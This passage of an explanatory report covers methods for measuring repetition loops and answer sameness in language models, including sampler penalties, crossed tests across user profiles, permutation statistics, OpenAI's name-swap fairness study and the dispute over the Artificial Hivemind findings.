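Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in the same family loop less, but Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between size and looping. The difference may come from combining two kinds of loop. In Duan and colleagues' results for Qwen3, loops of statements fell from 10.4% to 4.3% between the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models, but loops of digits rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. Statement loops are closer to what happens in contest problems.

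### Penalties on words already used

The usual remedy is to lower the score of any token that has already appeared. This penalty has three common versions, and a stricter method bans repeated runs altogether. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with their own, DRY, on three models of up to 7 billion parameters. They measured the share of steps at which the new token extended a repeated run of four or more tokens.

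| Method | What it does | Steps extending a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 12.4% |
| Presence penalty | subtracts a fixed amount from any token already used | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty | subtracts more for each earlier use | 9.7% |
| Repetition penalty | divides or multiplies the score of any token already used | 8.3% |
| DRY | penalizes only the continuation of a repeated run | 6.5% |
| N-gram blocking | forbids repeated runs | 4.3% |

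Blocking removes the most repetition, but it lowered Llama-3-70B-Instruct's accuracy by more than ten percentage points on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics.

A fixed penalty can't break a strong enough loop. Chen and Wang show that under top-p 0.9, subtracting 3 from the repeated token's score only raises the probability at which a loop locks from 0.9 to 0.9945, and many loops exceed that. A frequency penalty keeps growing and eventually breaks the loop if it counts over the whole text, but the popular program llama.cpp counts over only the last 64 tokens by default. With that limit, in ten of the eleven models, a moderate frequency penalty left at least 56% of phrases locked.

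The repetition penalty has a further defect. If a token already used has score z and the setting is θ, its new score is

z′ = z / θ if z ≥ 0, and z′ = z × θ if z < 0

A repetition penalty of θ = 1.3 lowers a repeated token's score from 13 to 10. Subtracting 12 from every score beforehand would not change the model's original probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between scores, but the penalty would then lower the same token's score by just 0.23, from 1 to 0.77. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) compared runs with 5 added to every score and runs with 5 subtracted. At θ = 1.3, between 58% and 96% of tokens differed, depending on the model. A setting that works well on one model may therefore be too strong or too weak on another.

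Strong penalties also suppress repetition that a task requires. Hollows asked a coding model for data in JSON, a format that requires repeated quotation marks, commas and brackets. The share of valid outputs was 97% without a penalty, 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at θ = 1.3.

The penalty can also corrupt ordinary phrases. When Lazaridis and colleagues set it to 1.30 on the Gemma 4 model E4B, "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus". The standard wording had appeared before, so the penalty pushed the model to an ungrammatical substitute. At the same setting, 22 of 30 attempts at a long Rust program ran to the length limit, with most of the code corrupted by invented commands such as "writable!" in place of "writeln!". At 1.15 all 30 attempts were sound, and the larger 31B model had no trouble even at 1.30.

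### DRY and its blind spot

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", avoids penalizing a word merely for having appeared before. It looks for the longest run at the end of the text that also occurred earlier, and penalizes the token that would continue the match. If the run has m tokens, the penalty is

λ × b^(m − a), for m of at least a

In llama.cpp the defaults are λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2. With these values, DRY lowers a token's score by 1.4 points if the token would continue a three-token match, and by about 70 if it would continue a ten-token match. To protect formatting, DRY restarts its count after line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, which its designers call *sequence breakers*.

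DRY's breakers also let some loops continue. If a repeated record has a colon or quotation mark every few words, the match never gets long enough for a large penalty. Chen and Wang tested this by inserting colons at regular intervals into repeated sentences. With six tokens between colons, 61% of the phrases that had locked without DRY stayed locked with it, compared with only 0.2% with eight tokens between colons. When six models wrote freely with DRY turned on, all 199 remaining loops had at most seven tokens between breakers. This limitation matters because loops are most common in structured output, where breakers are frequent.

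The fix adds a penalty that grows each time the same continuation occurs, regardless of sequence breakers. Across 1,800 structured outputs from five models, loops fell from 167 with DRY alone to 34 with the added penalty, and loops that reached the length limit fell from 150 to 0.

Chen and Wang found that DRY lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations keep reusing the same expressions. Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss on one of those sets with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so the loss may depend on the model. Replacing DRY's original penalty with the new one restored the accuracy but left more loops (92 of 1,800 outputs, one of which reached the limit).

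DRY also suppresses repetition that users want. When asked to repeat a text verbatim, models did so more than 90% of the time without DRY and about 10% of the time with it.

### Retraining the model or editing its neurons

Other remedies change the model instead of the sampler. RePAIR, a method from Lee and colleagues, takes a text that looped, generates an alternative continuation that didn't, and trains the model to prefer the alternative from the point where the loop began. It reduced repetition in pruned models and made them only slightly worse at predicting text.

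Liquid AI developed a related method that trains on preferences at the point where a loop starts. Lazaridis and colleagues tried it on Qwen3.5-4B with 20,000 training pairs. Of 400 test responses, 181 had looped before training and none did afterwards, but 113 of those 181 still ran to the length limit without finishing. Longer training brought some loops back and sharply lowered six of seven scores for general ability. For Gemma's E4B model, the procedure produced only about 2,000 pairs, and the method brought no net improvement.

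Lazaridis and colleagues edited individual neurons, the small units whose outputs a model combines at each layer. They recorded the model during a loop, estimated how much each neuron raised the probability of the repeated token, and then tested edits to the neurons that appeared to contribute most on complete responses. In E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output cut the number of loops from 13 to 0 in 128 responses.

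However, they had used those same prompts and random seeds to choose the neuron. On 96 new responses, the edit reduced loops only from 6 to 4, fixing five and causing three new ones. The number of responses that ended naturally fell from 90 to 81. Editing three neurons in E4B worked better, reducing loops from 18 to 2 in 96 new responses. It also outperformed all five random edits of the same size, which is some evidence that those neurons contribute to looping.

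An edit that reduces one kind of failure can cause another. When Lazaridis and colleagues let the 31B model write longer responses, the edited version produced fewer tight loops but often corrected itself endlessly over facts it couldn't recall, such as the title of an episode of *The Wire*. After the edit, 38 of 48 responses got stuck in some way, compared with 32 before.

### When repetition is legitimate

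Like songs, some other texts get a high repetition score for good reason. Code reuses commands, tables reuse units and labels, and long division can produce a repeating decimal.

Automatic detectors flag some outputs that aren't repetitive and miss some that are. Lazaridis and colleagues had people judge 81 outputs without seeing the detector's verdicts. The detector had flagged 41, and the reviewers agreed with 36. Four of the five false alarms came from lines where the model was checking its work, which looked repetitive only after the software had removed their content. The detector also missed 8 of the 44 outputs that the reviewers considered repetitive, mostly because the repeated blocks were too long or varied slightly.

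A tester can avoid many false alarms by comparing the response with a good answer to the same task. If a correct JSON file of the same length has an R of 0.6, a response with the same score is no cause for concern. Checking whether the response ended naturally or hit the length limit also helps, although a response that ended naturally can still contain a long repeated passage.

### Phrases that recur over a long conversation

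Checking each reply on its own can miss repetition across turns, such as a chatbot opening every reply with "Great question". *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses two measures to catch this. One is the share of sentences whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any sentence from an earlier turn. The other is the share of distinct four-word runs in the current turn that appeared in an earlier one. Both tend to rise as a conversation gets longer because there is more earlier text to match, so the baseline has to be a normal conversation of the same length.

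Sometimes the conversation itself causes the repetition. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models replied to each other and, in many conversations, ended up exchanging similar messages. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports one trial run of each of seven other speech models. Six began to repeat themselves, while LLaMA-Omni2 remained stable for 60 turns.

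A phrase can also recur without any copying, because the model would have chosen it anyway. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) works out how often this should happen for a model that ignores the earlier turns. If answer y has probability q(y), the chance that two independent answers match is

Σ q(y)²

With three possible openings at 80%, 10% and 10%, two replies will open the same way 66% of the time.

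A tester can tell copying from habit by sending the latest message again in a new session, without the earlier turns. If the phrase "Great question" disappears, the model was probably copying its own earlier replies or responding to something else in the conversation. If it is just as common as before, it is a habit that other users may well be seeing too.

R and the other within-response measures can't detect such a habit because each is computed from a single response. To find out how many people get the same line about a river, the tester has to send the request as other users.

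## Sending the same request as different users

In a *crossed test*, the tester sends every request under every user context, several times each. Because all the users ask for the same things, differences in their answers can't come from differences in what they asked. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the requests.
2. Build the user contexts.
3. Send every request under every context several times, each time in a fresh session.
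4. Record one or more features of each answer.
5. Compare the answers that one user gets with the answers that different users get.

A test with 20 requests, ten users and ten repeats produces 2,000 answers.

### Choosing the requests

Requests for stories, recommendations and advice leave the model room to vary. It helps to include some factual questions too, because changing a fact from one user to another, such as the capital of Australia, is a worse problem than changing a metaphor.

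One or two requests aren't enough, since a tiny change in wording can make a difference between users disappear. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a request for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often ChatGPT chose each meaning depended on the user's name, but this difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

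### Real and invented users

Testers can recruit real users or invent them. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) did both in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*. They paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, and also sent the prompts to the same models through a programming interface, which keeps no memory. When the prompt asked for companies, the version without memory recommended Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in the real accounts.

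That gap doesn't measure the effect of the users' histories alone. The chat apps may differ from the programming interface in other ways, such as the standing instructions a company adds to every chat. Each person also asked each question only once, so we don't know how much the answers would have varied if the same person had asked again.

Invented users are cheaper than real ones, and the tester can change one detail at a time. Wang and colleagues tried three kinds: random past chats, past chats relevant to the question, and a written profile. The profiles tended to produce the most varied recommendations, even more varied than those from real accounts. A single paragraph about the user may influence a model more than details scattered through a real account, so testing with profiles can exaggerate how much answers depend on the user in practice.

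Changing only the user's name is the cleanest test because the rest of the input stays identical, but a name reveals little about the user. A full profile is more likely to affect the answer, but it makes the cause of any difference harder to identify. In *PersonaScienceBench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work with simulated researchers whose profiles typically listed about 200 attributes. Background and communication style varied together, so the comparisons can't show which caused a difference. Changing a single attribute in one base profile avoids this problem. Varying writing style is realistic, since every user has one, but it also changes the words of the request.

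How the information reaches the model also matters. ChatGPT can get a user's name from its Memory feature or from Custom Instructions, a user-written profile. Eloundou and colleagues found about twice as many harmful stereotypes when the name was in Memory as when it was in Custom Instructions. A possible reason is that ChatGPT introduced Custom Instructions with a note that the profile was not relevant to 99% of requests.

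The profile also has to describe the person asking, as in "The user is a banker." A prompt that says "You are a banker" tests how the model imitates bankers rather than how it treats them. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, had GPT-5-mini answer survey questions in the role of 14,000 real Europeans. The profiles explained 73% of the variance in the model's answers and 19% of the variance in the real people's. The model's answers therefore depended very strongly on the profile, but this doesn't show what it would tell a user with that profile.

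### Keeping the wording and the session fixed

It is safest to send identical text for every user, because an effect of wording could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the user. Rewording a request tends to change answers more than resampling does. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four models on questions from three test sets, asking each question in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the disagreement rate was 17.2% between different wordings and 6.6% within the same wording.

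Even the tone of the instructions can have a large effect. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models questions from an international survey of values and placed their answers on a map of how countries differ. Switching the tone between neutral, friendly and combative moved one model by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between actual countries. For 42% of model-question pairs, the noise from rewording and resampling exceeded the spread between models. This noise figure is an upper bound because they added the two kinds of noise together.

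A tester who wants results that hold for more than one wording can write several versions of each request and send every version under every user context. Wording then becomes a third factor in the crossed test, and the tester can measure its effect separately from the effect of the user context.

Each answer should come from a fresh session, with memory turned off or under the tester's control. Opening a new chat isn't enough if the chatbot remembers earlier ones. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memories of its users and found that the system made 95% of them without a command from the user. A screenshot in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) shows ChatGPT saving a user's remark about preferring work-life balance.

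Memory carried over between requests can bias the test in either direction. If a tester poses as a banker and then as a poet from one account, the model may draw on what it saved about the banker when it answers the poet, which makes the two users' answers too similar. If each user has a separate account but memory stays on between repeats, the model may save an interest in rivers during one run and return to it in later ones. That user's answers then look more alike than they would by chance, and the tester sees a user effect that the profile didn't cause.

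Companies also change their products while a test is running. *Ask Again* (2026) repeated anonymous requests to three AI services through their websites and couldn't tell whether the variation came from the text generation, the web search, the routing of requests or experiments by the provider. If all the banker's requests went out on Monday and all the poet's on Tuesday, an overnight update would look like a difference between the two users. Sending the requests in random order spreads such changes evenly over the users.

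### Controls

Suppose the request is for dinner ideas, and the profile describes a vegetarian. Four controls help to interpret the answers:

| Control | What the model sees | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| No user context | The request alone | What the model answers by default |
| Irrelevant profile | An equally long profile about, say, the user's car | Whether any extra text changes the answer |
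| Mismatched profile | An equally long profile of someone who loves steak | Whether the answer follows the details of the profile |
| Positive control | An instruction to answer in French | Whether the test can detect a difference at all |

If the answers get longer with all three profiles, the extra text is probably the cause. If only the vegetarian's dishes leave out meat, the model is using the details in that profile.

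*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) describes adding "I love music" to a question about albums to see whether the answers would shift toward less common ones. Instead, the answers concentrated on *The Dark Side of the Moon*. Adding that the user was male changed nothing further, but adding that the user was female brought in *Rumours* as a second answer. Comparing only the male and female users, without a control that had no user context, would have missed the initial narrowing.

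This control also shows what a model could have guessed. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) put 1,000 questions about users' preferences to four models with no memory of the users. Each passed less than 3% of the time, so a much higher score with memory can't be luck.

The version of the request without user context needs as many repeats as the versions with it. Wang and colleagues compared ten simulated users with ten runs that had no user. For GPT-4o mini, on 23% of 514 multiple-choice questions, at least one user with a chat history got an answer that never appeared in the runs without a user. But another ten runs without a user would also have produced some new answers, so the 23% is hard to interpret without knowing how many.

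Priest's study of rewritten complaints included several controls. For each pair of texts, Priest measured the distance between the decision model's probabilities for the possible outcomes, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| Comparison | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Same text, scored twice | 0.021 |
| Same text, answer options in reverse order | 0.058 |
| Two rewrites in the style of the same persona | 0.091 |
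| Two rewrites in the styles of different personas | 0.092 |

Without the third row, the 0.092 would have looked like a response to the persona.

As positive controls, Priest also used complaints edited to include a documented bank error that had cost the customer money, and others edited to recast the problem as the customer's own mistake. The difference between these two versions was 49 to 387 times as large as the largest difference between personas, depending on the system. The systems were therefore sensitive to facts, and the small persona effects weren't a sign that they ignored their input. However, when two other language models compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals, one judged that 3.3% had changed a fact that could affect the outcome, and the other judged that 11.7% had.

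### Comparing 450 pairs with 4,500

Suppose ten users each send "Write a metaphor about time" ten times. The 100 answers form 4,950 pairs. Each user's ten answers form 45 pairs, so 450 pairs come from the same user and 4,500 from different users. The tester computes the similarity of every pair and averages the two sets separately. Three invented results show how to read the averages:

| Same user | Different users | Pattern |
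|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.83 | Sameness across users |
| 0.84 | 0.62 | Audience-shaped answers |
| 0.55 | 0.54 | Variety for everyone |

As in the entropy identity, the first column reflects how much answers vary by chance, and the gap between the columns reflects how much they depend on the user. Whether 0.83 is high depends on the request and the embedding model.

An average can also hide groups of users. Suppose five of the ten users are bankers and five are poets. Of the 4,500 pairs from different users, 2,000 are within a profession and 2,500 are between professions. If the similarity is 0.84 within a profession and 0.44 between professions, the average is 0.62, the same as in the second row. The model then gives one stock answer to bankers and another to poets. A table with the average similarity for each pair of users would show this, as well as any single user whom the model treats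 differently from everyone else.

### Shuffling the labels

A gap can arise by chance, and ordinary significance tests don't suit these data. They assume independent observations, but each answer appears in 99 of the pairs. A *permutation test* avoids the problem by asking how large a gap the same answers would show if the user labels meant nothing:

1. Compute the real gap between the two averages.
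2. Shuffle the user labels among the 100 answers, so that each user still has ten.
3. Compute the gap again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several thousand times.

The p-value is the share of gaps at least as large as the real one, counting the real one itself:

p = (1 + shuffles with a gap at least as large) / (1 + all shuffles)

If 3,000 of 9,999 shuffles produce a gap of 0.01 or more, p = 0.30, and the first row of the table is consistent with no user effect. If none produces a gap of 0.22 or more, p = 0.0001. With enough answers, even a gap of 0.01 can be statistically significant, so the tester should report the size of the gap as well as the p-value.

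With too few repeats, the test can't detect a difference between users. If two users get three answers each, the six answers can be divided into two sets of three in only ten ways, so p can't fall below 0.1 even if the two users' answers have nothing in common. With four answers each, there are 35 divisions, and p can be as low as 0.03.

With several requests, the tester shuffles labels within each request and adds up the gaps, so that differences between requests can't affect the result.

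Testing for a difference between groups requires a different shuffle. Suppose a tester wants to know whether gender matters and collects ten answers for each of five female and five male names. The tester has to keep each name's ten answers together and shuffle only the labels "female" and "male" among the names. Otherwise a quirk of one name could be mistaken for an effect of gender. In one of Eloundou and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT wrote a couplet about bananas for a user named Chiquita. Chiquita is also a banana brand, so if the name influenced the answer, the reason may have been the brand rather than the group the name was meant to represent.

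### Splitting the variation among request, user and chance

For a numerical feature, such as length or the amount of praise on a five-point scale, a *mixed-effects model* can analyse all the requests together. This is a statistical model that treats the score of each answer as a sum:

y = μ + a(request) + b(user) + c(request, user) + e

Here μ is the overall average, a is what the request adds for every user, b is what the user adds on every request, c is what a particular combination of request and user adds, and e is chance. The software estimates the variance of each term. *Machine individuality* (2026) uses the same structure to analyse how different language models rate words, with words in place of requests and models in place of users.

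For a fixed request, the share of variation that depends on the user is

(var b + var c) / (var b + var c + var e)

Suppose requests account for 60% of the variance in praise, users for 5%, combinations of user and request for 15%, and chance for 20%. Excluding the variance due to requests, the share that depends on the user is (5 + 15) / (5 + 15 + 20), or 50%. Reporting only the 5% would miss most of this dependence, which might consist of extra praise for a banker's poems and a poet's spreadsheets. The tester needs at least two answers per combination, because one isn't enough to separate the combination's effect from chance.

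Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* to find out how much of a model's output is due to chance. They sent each of 12 models ten different prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle, 100 times per prompt. Some prompts tried to raise creativity ("You are the most creative person on the planet"), while others only rephrased the request or added typing errors. An automated scorer rated the originality of every idea.

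| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Combination of prompt and model | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Resampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The experiment had no users, but its results can be used to estimate how much resampling affects a test that takes a single sample. If a tester tries each prompt once on one model, the model is constant and the second row drops out. Resampling then makes up 10.6 of the remaining 59.1 points (18%) for originality and 33.7 of 48.7 points (69%) for the number of ideas, so most of the apparent difference between prompts in the number of ideas would be due to chance. Averaging ten answers per prompt divides the variance from resampling by ten, which lowers the 69% to 18%.

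A test that compares users probably needs more repeats than these figures imply. Each response's originality score was an average over about 48 ideas, which smooths out much of the chance variation. A single metaphor would vary more. Several of the prompts were designed to change the answers, whereas most user profiles aren't. The prompts with minor changes are closer to what a name or a hobby adds, and they scored about the same as the original. Haase and colleagues found that average originality settles fairly quickly, but they recommend at least 50 samples to capture the full spread and the rare exceptional responses. They tested only one object, so the percentages may not apply to other tasks.

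### Guessing the user from the answer

Average similarity can miss a small but consistent difference. If a model gives everyone the same explanation but adds a safety warning only for some users, the embeddings may hardly change. A *classifier*, here a simple program trained to predict which user received an answer, can still detect the warning. The tester trains it on some of the answers, labelled by user, and tests it on the rest. With ten users, random guessing is right 10% of the time. Accuracy should stay near 10% for sameness across users and for variety for everyone, and rise well above 10% for audience-shaped answers.

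Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, built 17 chatbots that imitate members of the US central bank's rate-setting committee and asked each the same 30 questions. A classifier using embeddings identified the right member 48% of the time when each chatbot could consult three of the member's past statements, and 13% of the time when the chatbots had only a biography. Random guessing would be right 5.9% of the time. These chatbots played a role instead of answering a user, but the method is the same.

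The permutation test works for classifiers too. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), a judge model matches answers to one of 75 personas. The test shuffles the persona labels 10,000 times within each of 20 combinations of answering model and persona-building method, then adds up the correct matches. Shuffling within each combination prevents a difference between answering models from being mistaken for a difference between personas.

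If the classifier outputs probabilities, its average surprise at the true user sets a minimum for user dependence. For equally common users who all sent the same request,

user dependence ≥ log₂(number of users) − average surprise

With ten users, the first term is 3.32 bits. If the classifier's average log loss on new answers is 2.5 bits, user dependence is at least 0.82 bits. If the classifier fails to identify users, that is much weaker evidence that answers don't depend on the user, because a better classifier might succeed.

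A classifier can also succeed trivially, for example by recognizing a user whose answers all begin "Hi, Maria", so the tester should first delete names and anything copied from the profile. To find out whether the model has a general habit with a user, and not just a stock answer to one request, the tester should train the classifier on some requests and test it on others.

### Testing many features at once

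A tester might record each answer's length, opening, main image, reading level, amount of praise and a dozen other features. If 20 independent features are unrelated to the user, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 for 20 features. A permutation test then needs at least 399 shuffles, because p can't get that low with fewer. *Holm's method* is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Both methods limit the chance of even one false alarm.

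The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* accepts that some findings will be false and limits their expected share. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one for which

p ≤ 0.05 × rank / number of tests

and accepts it along with all the smaller ones. This suits a broad search for features to study further.

Priest used this method for the differences between personas. Priest also took the stronger precaution of registering the main hypotheses after exploring 2,000 complaints, then testing them once on 1,000 new ones. A pattern that appeared in the first set by chance would have been unlikely to appear again in the second.

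### OpenAI's name-swap study

Eloundou and colleagues wanted to know whether ChatGPT treats people differently because of their names. They took the first message from real conversations and had the model answer it again as if the user had a different name. The dataset contained 1.1 million English prompts from paying ChatGPT users, mostly from late 2023. A language model sorted the prompts into 66 tasks in nine domains, such as writing a cover letter or recommending restaurants. The study covered six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, and used 30 names to compare genders and 320 to compare Asian, Black, Hispanic and White users. For each prompt, the researchers drew two names from each group, which gave four pairs of answers to compare.

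GPT-4o then judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. At first, the researchers told it which answer had gone to whom, but it found a stereotype in nearly every difference, often even after they swapped the labels. They therefore hid the labels, and GPT-4o had to decide which answer would stereotypically go to which group.

Some stereotyped pairs arise by chance. Suppose a model gives career advice without regard to gender and recommends nursing or medicine at even odds. In a quarter of pairs, Mary hears about nursing and John about medicine. In another quarter it is the other way round. The researchers therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

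net rate = stereotyped pairs − reverse-stereotyped pairs

In the example, this is 25% − 25% = 0. The subtraction replaces repeated sampling for each name, so it is efficient for averages over many thousands of prompts. It doesn't measure total user dependence, because effects in opposite directions cancel and differences that don't match a stereotype aren't counted.

The study found no significant difference in answer quality between genders or races. On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks, especially writing stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. For the four models also tested before reinforcement learning, the finished versions had rates roughly 3 to 12 times lower.

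The researchers also had GPT-4o search for other features that differed between groups, and applied the Bonferroni correction. With up to 100,000 prompts per comparison, GPT-4o found many small differences. When it compared GPT-4o mini's answers to a female and a male name, it picked the answer to the female name as the simpler in language 52.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In stories, it picked the answer to the female name as more likely to use female pronouns for the main character 52.7% of the time.

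The finding on gender stereotypes is the most reliable part of the study, because human raters agreed with GPT-4o most closely there. For each comparison, about 40 people rated each of some 50 pairs of answers. Their average ratings correlated strongly with GPT-4o's for gender stereotypes (0.86), but less for Black–White (0.67) and Hispanic–White stereotypes (0.34). The correlation for simpler language was 0.48, so the 52.1% may reflect differences that people wouldn't notice.

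The study covered only English, two genders and four racial groups. Outsiders can't repeat it exactly because the prompts are private. Swapping the name also leaves the user's topic and writing style unchanged. The researchers replayed only first messages, because a different first reply would have changed what the user wrote next.

Later work has filled some of these gaps. Wang and colleagues' test used real accounts, including whatever ChatGPT and Gemini had learned about their owners. Priest varied writing style and found that the share of complaints that won money differed by less than half a percentage point between groups defined by age, education or social position. But when the same complaint was written in two styles, the decision about money differed 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. These differences went in both directions and mostly cancelled out in the group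 averages, as they would in OpenAI's net rate. Other researchers have changed the user's stated opinion instead of a name, mostly to study sycophancy.

In *PersonaScienceBench*, Wu and colleagues extended the test to whole conversations by having a model play the user. GPT-6 Astra worked on 200 scientific tasks with each of five simulated researchers, four with profiles and one without. Astra never saw the profiles and could learn about its partner only from the conversation. Wu and colleagues compared Astra's final messages by swapping the researchers' labels within each task, with Holm's correction for 20 tests. The messages differed significantly between all ten pairs of partners. But the four profiles listed Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin as primary languages, and Wu and colleagues warn that language may explain some of the difference. The simulated researchers also wrote different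 messages, so Astra wasn't answering identical text.

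## Judging how much sameness is too much

In a crossed test, answers to different users may have an average similarity of 0.83, almost the same as the similarity among repeated answers to one user. That shows the answers don't depend on the user. To judge whether 0.83 is too high, the tester also needs a *baseline*, the similarity to expect if nothing were wrong. A dispute over one study shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline.

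### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues studied how varied models' answers are when a request has many good answers. They chose 100 real requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, after human reviewers had confirmed that the requests were open-ended. They tested more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, and sampled 50 answers per request from each. They averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of answers a model gave to the same request.

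The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, where a case is one model answering one request. Answers from different models also resembled each other, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Some answers were identical. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of the model Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

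The study's best-known figure shows 1,250 metaphors about time, 50 from each of 25 models. An embedding has too many dimensions to draw, so the researchers used *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which the points vary most, and plotted the top two. The plot shows a large group of metaphors around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Jiang and colleagues call the overall pattern an "Artificial Hivemind" and worry that it could make human thinking more uniform. For comparison, answers they paired at random from the whole collection had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. In the current version of their paper, they caution that this comparison only gives a sense of scale and isn't a matched baseline.

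### A stricter baseline

Almost any sensible writer's answers to the same prompt would be more similar than unrelated answers, since sharing a topic is enough to raise the similarity score. As an example of unrelated answers, Schaeffer and colleagues pair a blurb for an invented religion with a short text on what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen.

A fairer baseline compares answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues built this baseline in two ways, using answers from 43 of the original models. For 50 requests, they clustered the answers by their embeddings and compared answers from different clusters. For each of 15 requests, they had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each of 100 answers, then compared answers with different labels. These comparisons produced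 the medians mentioned earlier, 0.72 with clusters and 0.70 with labels.

| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different clusters | 61% | 32% |
| Different idea labels | 54% | 20% |
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a run with a sampler meant to increase variety, and the ordinary settings gave figures at least as high. A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. But some convergence remains against the stricter baseline, since pairs in general exceed 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as pairs from different clusters and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different labels.

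The remaining excess is what we would expect if many answers repeat an idea. People repeat ideas too, so the excess doesn't show that models repeat them more than people would.

The stricter baseline may also be too high. It consists of answers by models, so if they all write in a similar style, that style raises the baseline and hides some of the sameness. Style alone adds almost nothing to similarity when the topics differ. Answers to different requests had a median similarity of 0.111 within one model and 0.109 across models. Style might still matter when the topic is the same, and only a comparison with human answers could show whether it does.

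No single similarity threshold suits every request. With the clustering method, the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 across requests. It was above 0.8 for 11 of the 50 requests, so a tester who used 0.8 as the cut-off would routinely mistake different ideas for convergence on those 11.

Another of the original measures has a similar problem. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers and found that they came from about eight models. If each model kept to its own ideas, all 50 would come from one model. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, each of the 25 models would have an 87.5% chance of appearing among 50 answers picked at random, so we would expect about 22 models (25 × 0.875). Eight lies between these extremes, but we don't know how many writers would appear in the top 50 if 25 people had written the answers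 independently.

### One dominant metaphor and a long tail

Schaeffer and colleagues also checked whether the time metaphors really form two groups. A two-dimensional plot can mislead here, because the top two directions captured only 18% to 19% of the variation in the original study's data. So they had Claude Fable 5 record what each metaphor compared time to, in 750 new answers from 15 mostly newer models and 2,150 answers from the original study.

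| Time compared to | New answers | Original answers |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |

The columns can add up to more than 100% because some answers give several metaphors. In both collections, one image dominates and many others appear rarely. The weaver is not among the two most common.

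This correction doesn't make the models look more original. Of the 750 new answers, 132 were menus of several metaphors, and these contained most of the less common ones. Among the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river, and the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86. Two people given random answers from this group would both get a river 72% of the time.

The tail shows that models sometimes produce other images without being asked, which matters in the dispute over whether better prompts can fix sameness or developers have to retrain the models.

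Time is also an unusually narrow topic. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors about eleven other subjects and labelled 100 sampled answers for each. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time, but only 23% of those about nature and 24% of those about food. Someone who judged models by the time example alone would overestimate how alike their metaphors usually are.

Jiang and colleagues showed that answers to the same open-ended request are very similar by a common measure, both within and between models. The similarity persisted in newer models, with an average of 0.805 among one model's metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that much of this similarity would remain even if the ideas were different, and that the two-group description of the time metaphors is wrong, but they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

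Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so models may use the comparison often because people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing, but didn't use them because they suspected AI had written most of them.

### What resampling shows about different users

Neither study varied the user context. Both changed the model and the request, and Schaeffer and colleagues also tried different wordings. In one, they told the model that it was a poet, but that isn't information about the user.

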